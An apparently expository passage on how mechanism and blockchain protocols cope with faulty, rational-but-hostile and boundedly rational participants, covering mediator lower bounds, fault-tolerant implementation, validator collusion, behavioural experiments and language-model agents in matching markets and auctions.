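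Robust equilibria are easier to find with a trusted mediator. In the generals' puzzle, for example, the general could give the order to the mediator, who could pass it on to everyone. In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2008) worked out when participants can replace the mediator by talking among themselves. The table shows how many participants this takes if the protocol must withstand one rational deviator and two arbitrary ones.

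| What the participants have | Condition | Smallest group for k = 1, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Private conversations only | n > 3k + 3t | 10 |
| Also known preferences and a way to punish deviators | n > 2k + 3t | 9 |
| Private conversations and cryptography | n > k + 3t | 8 |
| Private conversations and a way to address everyone at once | n > 2k + 2t | 7 |
| Cryptography and a trusted directory of everyone's keys | n > k + t | 4 |

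In the last three rows, the replacement is approximate, so a deviator might gain a tiny amount. The smaller groups also trust something else, such as whoever keeps the directory.

### Designing for faulty players

Economists had separately reached a similar idea. Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, considers a planner who knows that up to k of n participants may fail to act in their own interest, but not which ones or how. In a *k-fault-tolerant equilibrium*, each participant's action is best for them no matter how up to k others behave, as long as the rest play their equilibrium actions. With k = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and with k = n − 1 everyone has a dominant strategy.

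Eliaz also requires the outcome to remain one that the planner wants when up to k people deviate. Second-price auctions don't meet this requirement. Because they are strategy-proof, truthful bidding is best however many rivals are faulty, but one faulty bidder can win the item over the person who values it most by bidding above everyone's value.

Eliaz proved that a planner can meet both requirements if there are at least three participants, k is below n/2 − 1, and the goal satisfies two conditions. First, any outcome that all but one participant like best must be acceptable. The second condition, *k-monotonicity*, applies when a change in preferences makes an outcome unacceptable. There must then be a group of more than k participants who all previously liked the outcome at least as much as some alternative, and at least one of them must now prefer that alternative.

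The proof constructs a protocol. Suppose there are seven people, of whom up to two may be faulty. Each announces everyone's preferences, an outcome and a whole number. If at least five agree on the preferences and on an outcome that suits those preferences, that outcome takes effect. If exactly four agree, the other three can overturn the decision only if they all name the same alternative and none of them would prefer it according to the preferences the four announced. At least one of the three is not faulty and gains nothing by objecting if the four are telling the truth. In all other cases, whoever named the largest number chooses the outcome.

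For large groups, Eliaz's protocol can tolerate more faulty people than the one-third limit allows. With 100 participants, it can tolerate 48, while voting among the participants can tolerate only 33. Eliaz's limit is higher because the planner receives all the messages, so nobody can tell different people different things.

The non-faulty players must know each other's preferences and understand a procedure that ends in a contest to name the largest number. If they all believe that nobody is faulty, they may settle on a bad outcome. Eliaz presents the theory as a step towards including bounded rationality, but it only covers cases where a minority make mistakes and the majority make none. Even so, *Safe Implementation* (2023) lists it among the few works in this literature that consider what happens when people don't play the predicted equilibrium.

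### People who share for nothing

Eliaz's faulty players include people who understand the protocol but want something it doesn't offer, such as voters who stay at home to punish a candidate they would rather see win. Generosity may also lead people to act in ways a protocol doesn't reward, as on the file-sharing network Gnutella. Users could download files without offering any, and offering files used up bandwidth and risked a lawsuit. According to a study from 2000 that Halpern cites, almost 70% of users shared nothing, and the top 1% of sharers provided nearly half of all responses.

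Halpern suggests that the sharers may have enjoyed supplying everyone else's music. If so, they were rational, and the model had left out one of their motives. Other sharers may not have realised that their files were available. If these explanations are right, a clear notice saying "you are sharing these files" would stop the people who hadn't realised, but not those who enjoyed sharing.

Whatever the motive, the network relied on few people. In a network of 10,000 users, about 3,000 would share files, and 30 of them would give nearly half the responses. If those 30 left, people would find fewer files, but about half the responses would remain. A protocol can reasonably rely on volunteers when losing some of them only makes the service worse, but doing so is much riskier when the protocol fails altogether below some number of them, because an opponent could drive away or bribe 30 people.

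### Betting against the system

Ford and Böhme (2019), in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, argue that designers of open systems such as Bitcoin gain nothing by assuming that participants are rational. They call their argument, which has three premises, a rough and informal sketch.

1. Anyone can join anonymously at a modest price, so the police can't find or deter an attacker.
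2. The system is not the world's dominant economy, so outsiders can raise funds comparable to its total value, at least temporarily.
3. The system relies on its assumption. Some behaviour that it rules out as unprofitable would make it visibly fail, or at least make failure more likely.

A newcomer can then bet in an outside market that the system's currency will fall, and afterwards behave in the way the designers ruled out. When the system visibly fails, the price drops and the bet pays more than the newcomer lost inside the system, so a rational participant has a reason to act like a Byzantine one. Ford and Böhme conclude that an open system is secure only if it can withstand arbitrary behaviour, in which case the assumption of rationality is unnecessary.

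Ford and Böhme accept that the premise about openness has exceptions. Members of a closed group who know each other's identities and have signed contracts can sue, and users of a national digital currency with verified identities can go to jail. The argument also does not apply to the backup service, because its membership is controlled. It still applies to a system that only requires a deposit, because an attacker with outside funds can pay the deposit.

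The premise about funds also requires somebody to take the other side of the bet. Such bets exist, and *Your Loss is My Gain* (2026) describes them as simple to place, through lending services, against tokens that represent staked coins. But whoever takes the other side must believe that the system is safe. Traders who accepted Ford and Böhme's argument would demand a high price, and a very large bet might alert other traders. Ford and Böhme assume that the attacker builds up the bet gradually. They add that outside markets grow as a system succeeds, so a system that relies on rationality becomes less secure as it becomes more valuable.

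The profit also depends on how far the price falls. Suppose the attack costs 20 inside the system. If the price falls by 30%, any bet above about 67 makes a profit, but if it falls by 8%, the bet must exceed 250. Falls of both sizes are realistic. According to *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins* (2026), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain fell by about 30% within hours of a large theft in 2016. After a theft from the Ronin network in 2022, Ronin's own token fell by 20–22% in a day and a related one by about 8%. These thieves took coins directly, and the 2016 theft exploited a faulty program running on Ethereum, not a flaw in its protocol. The figures support the claim that visible failures lower prices, but they aren't evidence that anyone has caused a failure to profit from the fall.

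A system that assumes rational participants relies on that assumption almost by definition, but this doesn't support a conclusion as strong as Ford and Böhme's. Their argument shows that one well-funded attacker could profit. Thousands of ordinary participants who place no outside bets may still need a reason to store files or check transactions, and incentives can give them one. Ford and Böhme allow for something similar under the name "weak rationality", in which rewards attract people who then mostly behave honestly. The security of such a system depends on their honesty, so its designer should say how many honest people it needs.

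Ford and Böhme suggest that attacks on large systems are rare because of frictions such as risk aversion. Loss aversion would be another friction, but the people who choose to attack will be the least loss-averse.

*Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on price falls. It shows that agreements made outside a blockchain can lead its participants to collude, and warns that assuming rationality may create a false sense of security.

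### Coalitions of validators

Validators who already belong to a proof-of-stake blockchain can also collude to get two conflicting versions of the record accepted, which lets them spend the same coins in both. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2022), in *TRAP*, proposed to break up such coalitions by paying members to betray them. Their protocol delays each final decision so that a member who has helped to create a conflict can submit the signatures that prove it. One informer then receives a reward, taken from the deposits of the others who caused the conflict. If the reward is larger than a member's share of the stolen money, every rational member would rather inform.

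This works when n is greater than both 1.5k + 3t and 2(k + t), where k is the number of rational participants and t the number of Byzantine ones. A group of seven could therefore include three participants who might break the rules, two rational and one Byzantine, whereas the one-third limit allows only two. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli also prove that no protocol can exceed the one-third limit in this setting without rewarding betrayal. *SNARE* (2026) extends the method to protocols that assume fewer than a fifth of participants are Byzantine.

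Informing is the best choice for someone who cares only about money, but many people repay loyalty even when it costs them. Members of a coalition who have dealt with each other for years might keep quiet even when informing would pay more. Informing is also only sure to pay more if there is a limit on how much the coalition can steal. *CoBRA* points out that a single decision may have such a limit, but a blockchain keeps making decisions, so the possible theft keeps growing.

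*CoBRA* proves that when message delays have no known limit, the usual voting protocols fail once rational and Byzantine validators together reach a third of the total, if users rely on the votes they are shown. Replacing honest validators with rational ones therefore does not help by itself, because Byzantine validators can bribe the rational ones. If everyone knows the longest possible delay, the limit rises to two-thirds, which *CoBRA* reaches with up to a third of validators Byzantine and another third rational. The protocol caps the value of transactions that validators can confirm within the delay, so that cheating costs more than it brings in. It confirms transactions at once when more than five-sixths of validators have demonstrably taken part, which was true of over 99% of the Ethereum and Cosmos blocks examined. *STAKE* (2026) also relies on deposits, and works when rational and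 Byzantine participants together make up less than two-thirds of the total.

Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo (2026), in *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty*, do not rely on any honest validators. Just under a third of their validators are Byzantine and the rest are rational. Users send each proof of payment they receive to *full nodes*, computers that store and pass on such proofs, then wait to see whether a conflicting proof appears. As long as at least one full node is honest and always online, two honest users never accept conflicting records, whatever the validators do. Nobody needs to know which full node is honest.

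Avarikioti and colleagues also measure how far Byzantine validators can use their earnings to bribe others into leaving out transactions. If they provide 33 of the 67 signatures on a block, their rewards let them exclude transactions carrying less than 49% of the available fees. Beyond that, they must pay one coin of their own for each coin of fees they exclude. The protocol now depends on a full node that holds no deposit and earns no reward, much as Gnutella depended on its most generous users, but one such volunteer is far easier to find than the honest two-thirds of validators it would otherwise need.

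Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, question whether slashing prevents coalitions from forming. They show that rational validators can find out whether enough others would join before anyone does anything punishable. This contradicts the usual argument that validators can't look for accomplices without breaking the rules and losing their deposits. Nobody loses anything if too few are willing, and a large enough coalition controls the process that would have to carry out the penalty, because a slashing takes effect only when validators include it in the record. Raising the deposit therefore doesn't help, and the attack remains an equilibrium however small the gain.

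The construction is idealised. It needs a larger coalition than creating a conflict requires, and it leaves out the fall in the coins' value, which would hurt attackers who still hold them. An outside bet of the kind Ford and Böhme describe would turn that fall into a profit. An equilibrium also doesn't mean the attack will happen, since validators who expect no one else to join have nothing to gain by trying. Chung and Liu-Zhang accept that slashing may still be useful against carelessness, and validators are often slashed for operating errors. For coalitions, they suggest that the only effective remedy may be enforcement from outside the protocol, such as a court or a vote by users to restore the record.

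### Predictable mistakes in large numbers

Most of the departures from rationality that behavioural economists have found are milder than Byzantine behaviour, and a designer who treats every confused person as an arbitrary participant loses useful information. In the Pittsburgh experiment on reporting probabilities, 53% of reports on uneven chances were false among people who saw the full numbers. A protocol that works only when fewer than a third of reports are arbitrary would have no guarantee with such a group. But the errors went in both directions, and at most 36% of reports erred on the same side of the truth. If those rates held for each question, the median report would still have been correct.

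Mistakes are more dangerous when many people make them at once. In *On Blockchain We Cooperate* (Zhang and Tian, 2022), validators copy whatever has paid well so far instead of looking ahead. Depending on the starting conditions and the payments, they may all end up honest, all end up dishonest, or settle into a mixture. In every case, imitation means that their choices are no longer independent.

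Suppose a protocol has 100 participants and tolerates 33 faults, and each participant makes a mistake in 10% of rounds. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of 34 or more in the same round is less than one in ten billion. Now suppose instead that the mistakes come from a notice that is confusing in one round out of five and then misleads half the participants. Each person still makes a mistake in 10% of rounds, but in a confusing round about 50 people make one at the same time, so the protocol fails in about 20% of rounds. A bug in default software that most participants use would have the same effect.

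The designer can reduce the risk without making anyone more careful. If two people write separate notices, each notice goes to half the participants, and whether one notice is confusing in a given round is independent of whether the other is, the protocol fails about 4% of the time.

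## Whether stakes, experience, markets and software restore rational play

High stakes, experience, markets and software each restore rational play in some protocols but not in others. A defender of a protocol can accept all the laboratory evidence and still argue that people buying a house think harder than students playing for $8, and that practice teaches them the right move. The defender can add that people who never learn it lose money in markets, and that software can calculate it for everyone else.

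### Higher stakes

Thinking takes effort, and a student who loses 8 cents by misreporting a probability has little reason to spend ten minutes working out the best report. Under the exponential formula for imperfect choice, raising every payment a hundredfold can increase the share of people who choose correctly from 52% to nearly 100%.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, compared bonuses that differed by a factor of 100. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi two questions for a flat fee, then two questions of a different kind with a bonus for a correct answer. They randomly assigned each session a bonus of either 130 shillings ($1.30) or 13,000 shillings, which was more than the median student's monthly income.

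The questions had right answers. One asked how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer if 1% of women have it, the test detects 80% of cases, and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. The answer is about 8%, but people who overlook how rare the disease is give a much higher figure. Another question showed four cards reading 3, 8, green and brown, and asked which to turn over to check whether every even card is green on the back. The right cards are 8 and brown, but many people choose green. The easiest questions invited a quick wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, the quick answer is that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.

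| Task | Correct with the ordinary bonus | Change with the hundredfold bonus (percentage points) | Largest improvement the data allow (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | +10 | 18 |
| Rare conditions, stated as percentages | 11% | −3 | 4 |
| Rare conditions, stated as counts with a diagram | 25% | +8 | 18 |
| Cards with numbers and colours | 19% | −5 | 3 |
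| Cards about checking ages in a bar | 59% | +3 | 14 |

Only the first change is statistically significant. In another task, an irrelevant number drawn from the student's phone number and year of birth biased students' estimates as much under the large bonus as under the small one. Students tried harder for the large bonus, taking about 40% longer to answer, but an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers and Harvard students to forecast the results, and these forecasters expected the large bonus to improve performance by about a quarter.

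The card problem matters most for protocols because it tests contingent reasoning, which a sealed bidder needs to see that truthful bidding is best. Raising the bonus a hundredfold did not improve performance on it. Similarly, in Li's serial dictatorship experiment, the error rate among people submitting lists stayed at about 40% when prizes were twelve times as large. The exponential formula fails here because it assumes that people perceive the payoff difference, at least dimly. A larger prize for turning over the brown card doesn't help someone who doesn't see why that card matters.

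The Nairobi students had at most 100 minutes and nobody to consult, whereas a telecommunications company with a billion dollars at stake can hire an auction theorist. Large stakes can therefore improve play by giving participants a reason to pay for expertise. That helps only participants who know they need advice, and the students didn't seem to. On a scale from 0 to 7, they rated their confidence in their card answers at 6.2 on average.

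Stakes change play in games where people can already see which action pays more. Enke and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger payments brought play closer to equilibrium, and others in which responders stopped refusing unequal offers. In the traveller's dilemma, a larger penalty pushed claims down to the minimum. Larger stakes can also move people away from the standard model. In experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people became more risk-averse as real payments grew, which is a problem for protocols that assume participants care only about their average payoff.

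### Practice and professional experience

The best evidence that experience makes people behave more rationally comes from John List's experiments at sports card markets. He gave people a mug or a chocolate bar and offered to swap it for the other. If people had no attachment to what they had just received, about half should swap. Ordinary visitors seldom did, as loss aversion predicts, but professional dealers swapped nearly half the time. The dealers had learned to part with things by trading cards, and this carried over to mugs and chocolate, though some of the difference may be selection, since people who hate parting with things make poor dealers.

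Other professional skills don't transfer well to new settings. In 1989 Douglas Dyer, John Kagel and Dan Levin had construction executives and students bid in a laboratory for a job whose cost was the same for every bidder but unknown. Suppose the job will cost 100, five firms estimate 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, and each adds 5 for profit. The firm that estimated 80 wins at 85 and loses 15. This is called the *winner's curse*, and it arises because the winner tends to be the bidder with the most optimistic estimate. The executives suffered from it much as the students did. Dyer and Kagel later found that construction firms avoid the curse in their own trade through knowledge and customs specific to it, including familiarity with particular kinds of job and a custom of letting a bidder withdraw after an arithmetic mistake.

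Experience on eBay does not seem to restore rational play. Rodney Garratt, Mark Walker and John Wooders ran second-price auctions with very experienced eBay traders, who were used to a similar format. The traders bid their exact values no more often than novices had in earlier experiments, but unlike the novices, they did not tend to overbid.

Professionals also keep some of their biases in their own work. Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer studied 2.5 million putts by professional golfers, whose results depend only on their total number of strokes. The golfers were about two percentage points less likely to make a putt for birdie, one stroke under par, than a comparable putt for par. Loss aversion persisted despite years of practice and large prizes. The effect is small, though, and a protocol could tolerate many such errors.

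People learn from repeated play only what the feedback shows them. Suppose a bidder in second-price auctions always bids 12 for items worth 10, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. In 30 auctions, the bidder wins about 18 times, 15 at a profit and 3 at a loss. Bidding 10 would have kept the 15 profitable wins and avoided the 3 losses, but the bidder sees only that most wins are profitable. This may be why bidders in Kagel's sealed-bid auctions were still overbidding after 30 rounds, while people in ascending auctions, who must choose whether to keep bidding once the price passes their value, learned quickly.

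Complicated strategies are harder to learn through experience. Under the *Boston mechanism*, a school admissions rule that makes places final in every round, an applicant may do better by ranking a safe school first. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) reports that when Clayton Featherstone and Muriel Niederle tested the mechanism with people who could practise, many gave up on truthful lists but did not find the best untruthful ones, even after repeated play in a simple setting. A designer who relies on experience to produce a complicated equilibrium may get participants who misreport their preferences and still don't play the equilibrium strategy.

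### Whether markets correct errors

Economists often reply that a market needs only some rational people, because they cancel out everyone else's mistakes by profiting from them. Camerer and Fehr (2006) argue in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* that the outcome depends on the incentives that one group's behaviour creates for the other.

Suppose a storage network pays 1,000 a day to the people who keep files in region A and 1,000 to those in region B, and each region's members share the money equally. With 100 participants, the equilibrium is 50 in each region, earning 20 each. Now suppose 30 people choose A without thinking because it comes first on the screen. The other 70 compare earnings and settle with 20 of them in A and 50 in B. The network is as balanced as if all 100 had been rational, and the careless people earn 20 like everyone else. If 60 people choose A without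 thinking, the other 40 all choose B, which reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. Those 40 earn 25 each, while the careless earn about 17.

In other protocols, rational participants do best by copying the error. Suppose 100 people report the price of a commodity, and the protocol pays more the closer a report is to the average of all reports. The true price is 100, but 30 people misread the unit and report 160. If the other 70 report honestly, the average is 118. If all 70 foresee this, they report 118 instead, which raises the average to about 131. If they foresee that too, they report 131, and the average rises again. The only equilibrium is for everyone to report 160, so the 70 people who know the right price end up reporting the wrong one, and they reach it sooner if they reason better.

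The designer can fix this by paying participants for closeness to the median, the middle report when all are sorted by size. With 70 reports of 100 and 30 of 160, the median is 100, so an informed participant has no reason to follow the mistaken ones. The fix fails if more than half of the participants misread the unit.

Economists call actions *strategic substitutes* when people do better by doing the opposite of others, as with the two regions, and *strategic complements* when they do better by doing the same. Fehr and Tyran (2008), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, compared the two in an experiment on how prices adjust to a new equilibrium. Prices moved to the new level extremely quickly with substitutes. They moved very slowly with complements because people expected others' prices to stay near the old ones. People's expectations were also considerably more rational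 with substitutes, so the protocol affected both how well they predicted each other and how much their errors mattered.

Camerer and Fehr apply the same reasoning to selfishness. A selfish minority can determine the outcome by forcing fair-minded people to imitate it, as when nine proposers compete for one responder. A cooperative minority can also determine the outcome by giving selfish people a reason to cooperate, as in the public goods game with punishment. A designer therefore cannot predict how a protocol will turn out just from the number of selfish people in a population.

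Rational people can correct a mistake only if the protocol lets them act against it. On an exchange, a trader who thinks a share is overpriced can bet that its price will fall. In an auction, nobody can bet against an overbidder, so the highest bids set the price however many rational bidders take part.

Markets might also reduce errors if the people least prone to them take part most heavily. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) tested this in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, using betting markets, auctions and committees. Letting people choose how heavily to take part greatly reduced some errors, left others unchanged and made others worse. The effect depended largely on whether the people who were right were also more confident.

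Suppose 40 of 100 people know the right answer to a yes-or-no question. If each of them bets 3 and each of the others bets 1, two-thirds of the money is on the right answer. If the 60 who are wrong are more confident and bet 2 each while the others bet 1, only a quarter of the money is on the right answer. A designer can run a pilot that asks for an answer and a confidence rating together, to check whether the people who are right are also more confident. Betting would probably work badly on the Nairobi card problem, where confidence was high although most answers to the abstract version were wrong.

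### Software between the user and the protocol

People rarely follow a blockchain protocol by hand. They install software that follows it for them. *Software and Bounded Rationality* (Buterin, 2014), written by a co-founder of Ethereum before that blockchain launched, therefore proposes treating each participant as two kinds of agent, the user and the providers of the user's software. Users have limited technical ability and mostly just choose which program to install. They look for programs that are useful, easy to start, well known and apparently legitimate, and then leave the settings alone. Providers want profit, reputation or the satisfaction of helping people, and they want to avoid extra work and imprisonment.

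Software defaults can explain why some protocols work better than their incentives suggest. On the file-sharing network BitTorrent, people who have finished downloading a file often keep uploading it to others, even though uploading uses bandwidth, carries legal risk and earns nothing. Buterin argues that software providers turn uploading on by default because they want their programs to be useful, and few users bother to turn it off. The supply of uploads still falls far short of what the network could use.

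Buterin models the default effect as a psychological cost of switching. Suppose a modified program would earn its user an extra 2 a month by breaking the protocol's rules, but finding, installing and trusting it feels like a cost of 50. Someone who looks a year ahead expects to gain only 24, so they stay with the honest program. If a provider then publishes a well-advertised version that installs with one click, the cost may fall to 5, and the same person switches. The protocol's payments haven't changed, but breaking its rules is now worthwhile for every user like this one. A designer who relies on defaults therefore has to consider what the few people who write the software stand to gain.

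Buterin gave an example from the proof-of-stake blockchains of the time, in which a validator could vote for both versions of a split record at no cost and collect rewards on whichever survived. Ordinary users would do this only if some provider wrote the feature and advertised it. But companies that held coins for many customers had the skill to write it themselves, and less to lose if the coins fell in value. So the default effect protected the protocol only where ordinary people controlled their own coins.

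Counting providers as participants, rather than just computers, also makes other weaknesses visible. Some wallets require two of three keys to spend coins. The user holds one, the wallet company holds another, and the third is a backup, so in principle no single thief can take the money. In 2014, however, most such wallets were web applications, and the company that held the second key also wrote the program in which the user typed the first. A dishonest company, or someone who hacked it, could get both keys by changing a little code.

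Running the same software also exposes participants to the same faults. When Buterin wrote, Bitcoin had thousands of nodes, and the chance that many would go wrong independently was tiny. But the network had already failed twice, which he blamed on essentially all the nodes running one program.

In 2010 someone created a transaction that paid out two amounts of about 92 billion bitcoins each, although the system will never issue more than 21 million. The sum of the two amounts exceeded the largest number the program could store and wrapped round to almost zero, so every node running the program accepted the payment as small and legitimate. Developers fixed the bug, and the network discarded the affected part of the record after nine hours.

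In 2013 a new version of the Bitcoin software unintentionally removed a bug that had made nodes reject blocks needing too many database operations. When such a block appeared, nodes running the new version accepted it while those running older versions rejected it, so the blockchain split. Reuniting it took six hours, during which someone stole $10,000 from a payment company by spending the same coins on both branches.

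The 2013 failure fits Buterin's diagnosis less neatly than the 2010 one. The record split because nodes ran different code, and it would not have split if everyone had stayed on the old version. Running several programs therefore helps only if enough participants still agree when one program fails. In a voting protocol that needs more than two-thirds of participants to agree, a bug in one of four equally popular programs leaves 75% working, so the protocol continues. If there are only three such programs, the bug leaves exactly two-thirds and the protocol stops. A designer who wants software to make participants reliable must also keep any one program from becoming too popular, even though users prefer the best-known one.

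Software that only advises people does less to restore rational play than software that acts for them. In the Pittsburgh experiment, people who had the calculator still gave false reports on 40% of the uneven chances.

Buterin called it "a dangerous game" to build protocols on particular features of human psychology. Education or changing culture may weaken a bias, and people increasingly act through machines that don't have it. He thought the desire for money was a safer foundation because it is simple and strong, though it isn't people's only motive. His warning applies to some of the remedies that behavioural research suggests. For example, a scheme that catches liars because they reason only a step or two ahead stops working when someone publishes a program that looks further ahead.

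### Language models as participants

Some people now delegate choices to language models, which can read a protocol's rules and act on them. Hoshino and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matching markets with five applicants and five places, where every agent knew everyone's preferences. They ran 100 trials in each setting and gave the models the same explanations of two matching rules that people had received in an earlier experiment. The rules were deferred acceptance and an *efficiency-adjusted* version of it, which cancels applications that push somebody else out without winning the applicant a place. The adjusted version can give applicants better results, but it sometimes rewards them for submitting a false preference list.

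| Rule | Truthful lists, language models | Truthful lists, people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | 87% | About 70% |
| Serial dictatorship in random order | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The first two rows cover only markets in which a false list could have benefited the participant who submitted it under the adjusted rule. The third row is a looser comparison because the people and the models had different instructions. Even so, the models followed the theory's recommendation far more often than people did. GPT-5.2 ran without its extended reasoning mode, so it could probably have done better.

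The models' skill is a problem for rules that depend on human restraint. People were more truthful under the adjusted rule than under deferred acceptance, although only deferred acceptance makes truth a dominant strategy. The models were more truthful under deferred acceptance. Under the Boston mechanism they often misreported and got better places by doing so, which Featherstone and Niederle's participants had not learned to do. A school system that dropped a strategy-proof rule because families seemed honest without it could lose that honesty once families used agents.

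The models still made mistakes. Under the adjusted rule, false lists often gave the agent no benefit or left it worse off. Gemini was truthful only 70–90% of the time under top trading cycles, where telling the truth is always the best strategy. GPT-5.2 was less truthful when the same market involved jobs instead of schools. Some agents also named the rule and its dominant strategy without prompting, so part of their success came from recognising a textbook case. Agents can't recognise a new protocol this way, so its designer should test them on the actual rules.

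Whether these errors resemble human ones depends on the model. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested four older models, chosen because they still make mistakes: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. In second-price auctions with values from 0 to 49, all four bid too little on average, by between 0.5 and 5.3, while people usually bid too much. An ascending clock helped the models, as it helps people, and cut the worst model's average shortfall from 5.3 to 0.3. Adding a sentence explaining why reporting true preferences is safe in deferred acceptance cut the error in the models' lists from 4.2% to 0.2%. Prompts to think through the rounds or consider what rivals believed generally made play worse. Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models were already close to truthful, so these aids had little to correct.

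*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* compares five language models with people across a wider range of auctions. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly at equilibrium when bidders knew what the item was worth to them. When the item had the same unknown value for everyone, however, all five models, like people, suffered more from the winner's curse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. The strongest models are a poor guide to human bidding because they make so few mistakes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which answer without lengthy reasoning, give a rough idea of which formats people find difficult, but not of how far or in which direction people will err. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, made large errors and ranked the formats in the opposite order to people.

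If most applicants use agents built on the same model, one misleading sentence in the rules can lead those agents to submit the same false preference list thousands of times. An agent also follows its user's instructions, so a user who fears losses can tell it to stay out of a protocol that requires deposits, and a user who wants revenge can tell it to refuse an offer.

### Which protocols each defence protects

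| Defence | Protects | Does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes | Protocols where people can see the better action but the difference was too small to matter, as in the traveller's dilemma | Sealed-bid auctions and other protocols where seeing the better action takes contingent reasoning |
| Experience | Protocols that people use often and that show them each mistake, such as ascending auctions | Admissions, which most people go through once, and sealed bids, where the feedback hides the error |
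| Markets | Protocols where rational participants earn more by doing the opposite of the mistaken ones, such as sharing a reward between regions | Schemes that pay people for agreeing with the average, and auctions where the most optimistic bidders set the price |
| Software | Protocols where the best action follows from facts the user can enter, such as a value or a true ranking | Protocols where one program runs most of the participants, and decisions that turn on fear of loss or resentment |

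Higher stakes, experience and markets do little to restore rational play in school matching. The stakes are already high, each family applies once, and no family can profit by correcting another's list. The remaining option is help with the list from an adviser or program that families trust, but this will not persuade a student who leaves out a favourite school to avoid disappointment.

Blockchain validators act through software, repeat the same task thousands of times, and soon see a penalty for an ordinary fault, so individual slips should become rare. Their protocol is still exposed to a bug in a popular program or a provider changing the default. Fear of losing the deposit can also keep honest people from joining.

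Software helps least in schemes that elicit people's beliefs. A program can calculate that someone who believes an event has a 30% chance should report 30%, but the person has to supply that estimate.
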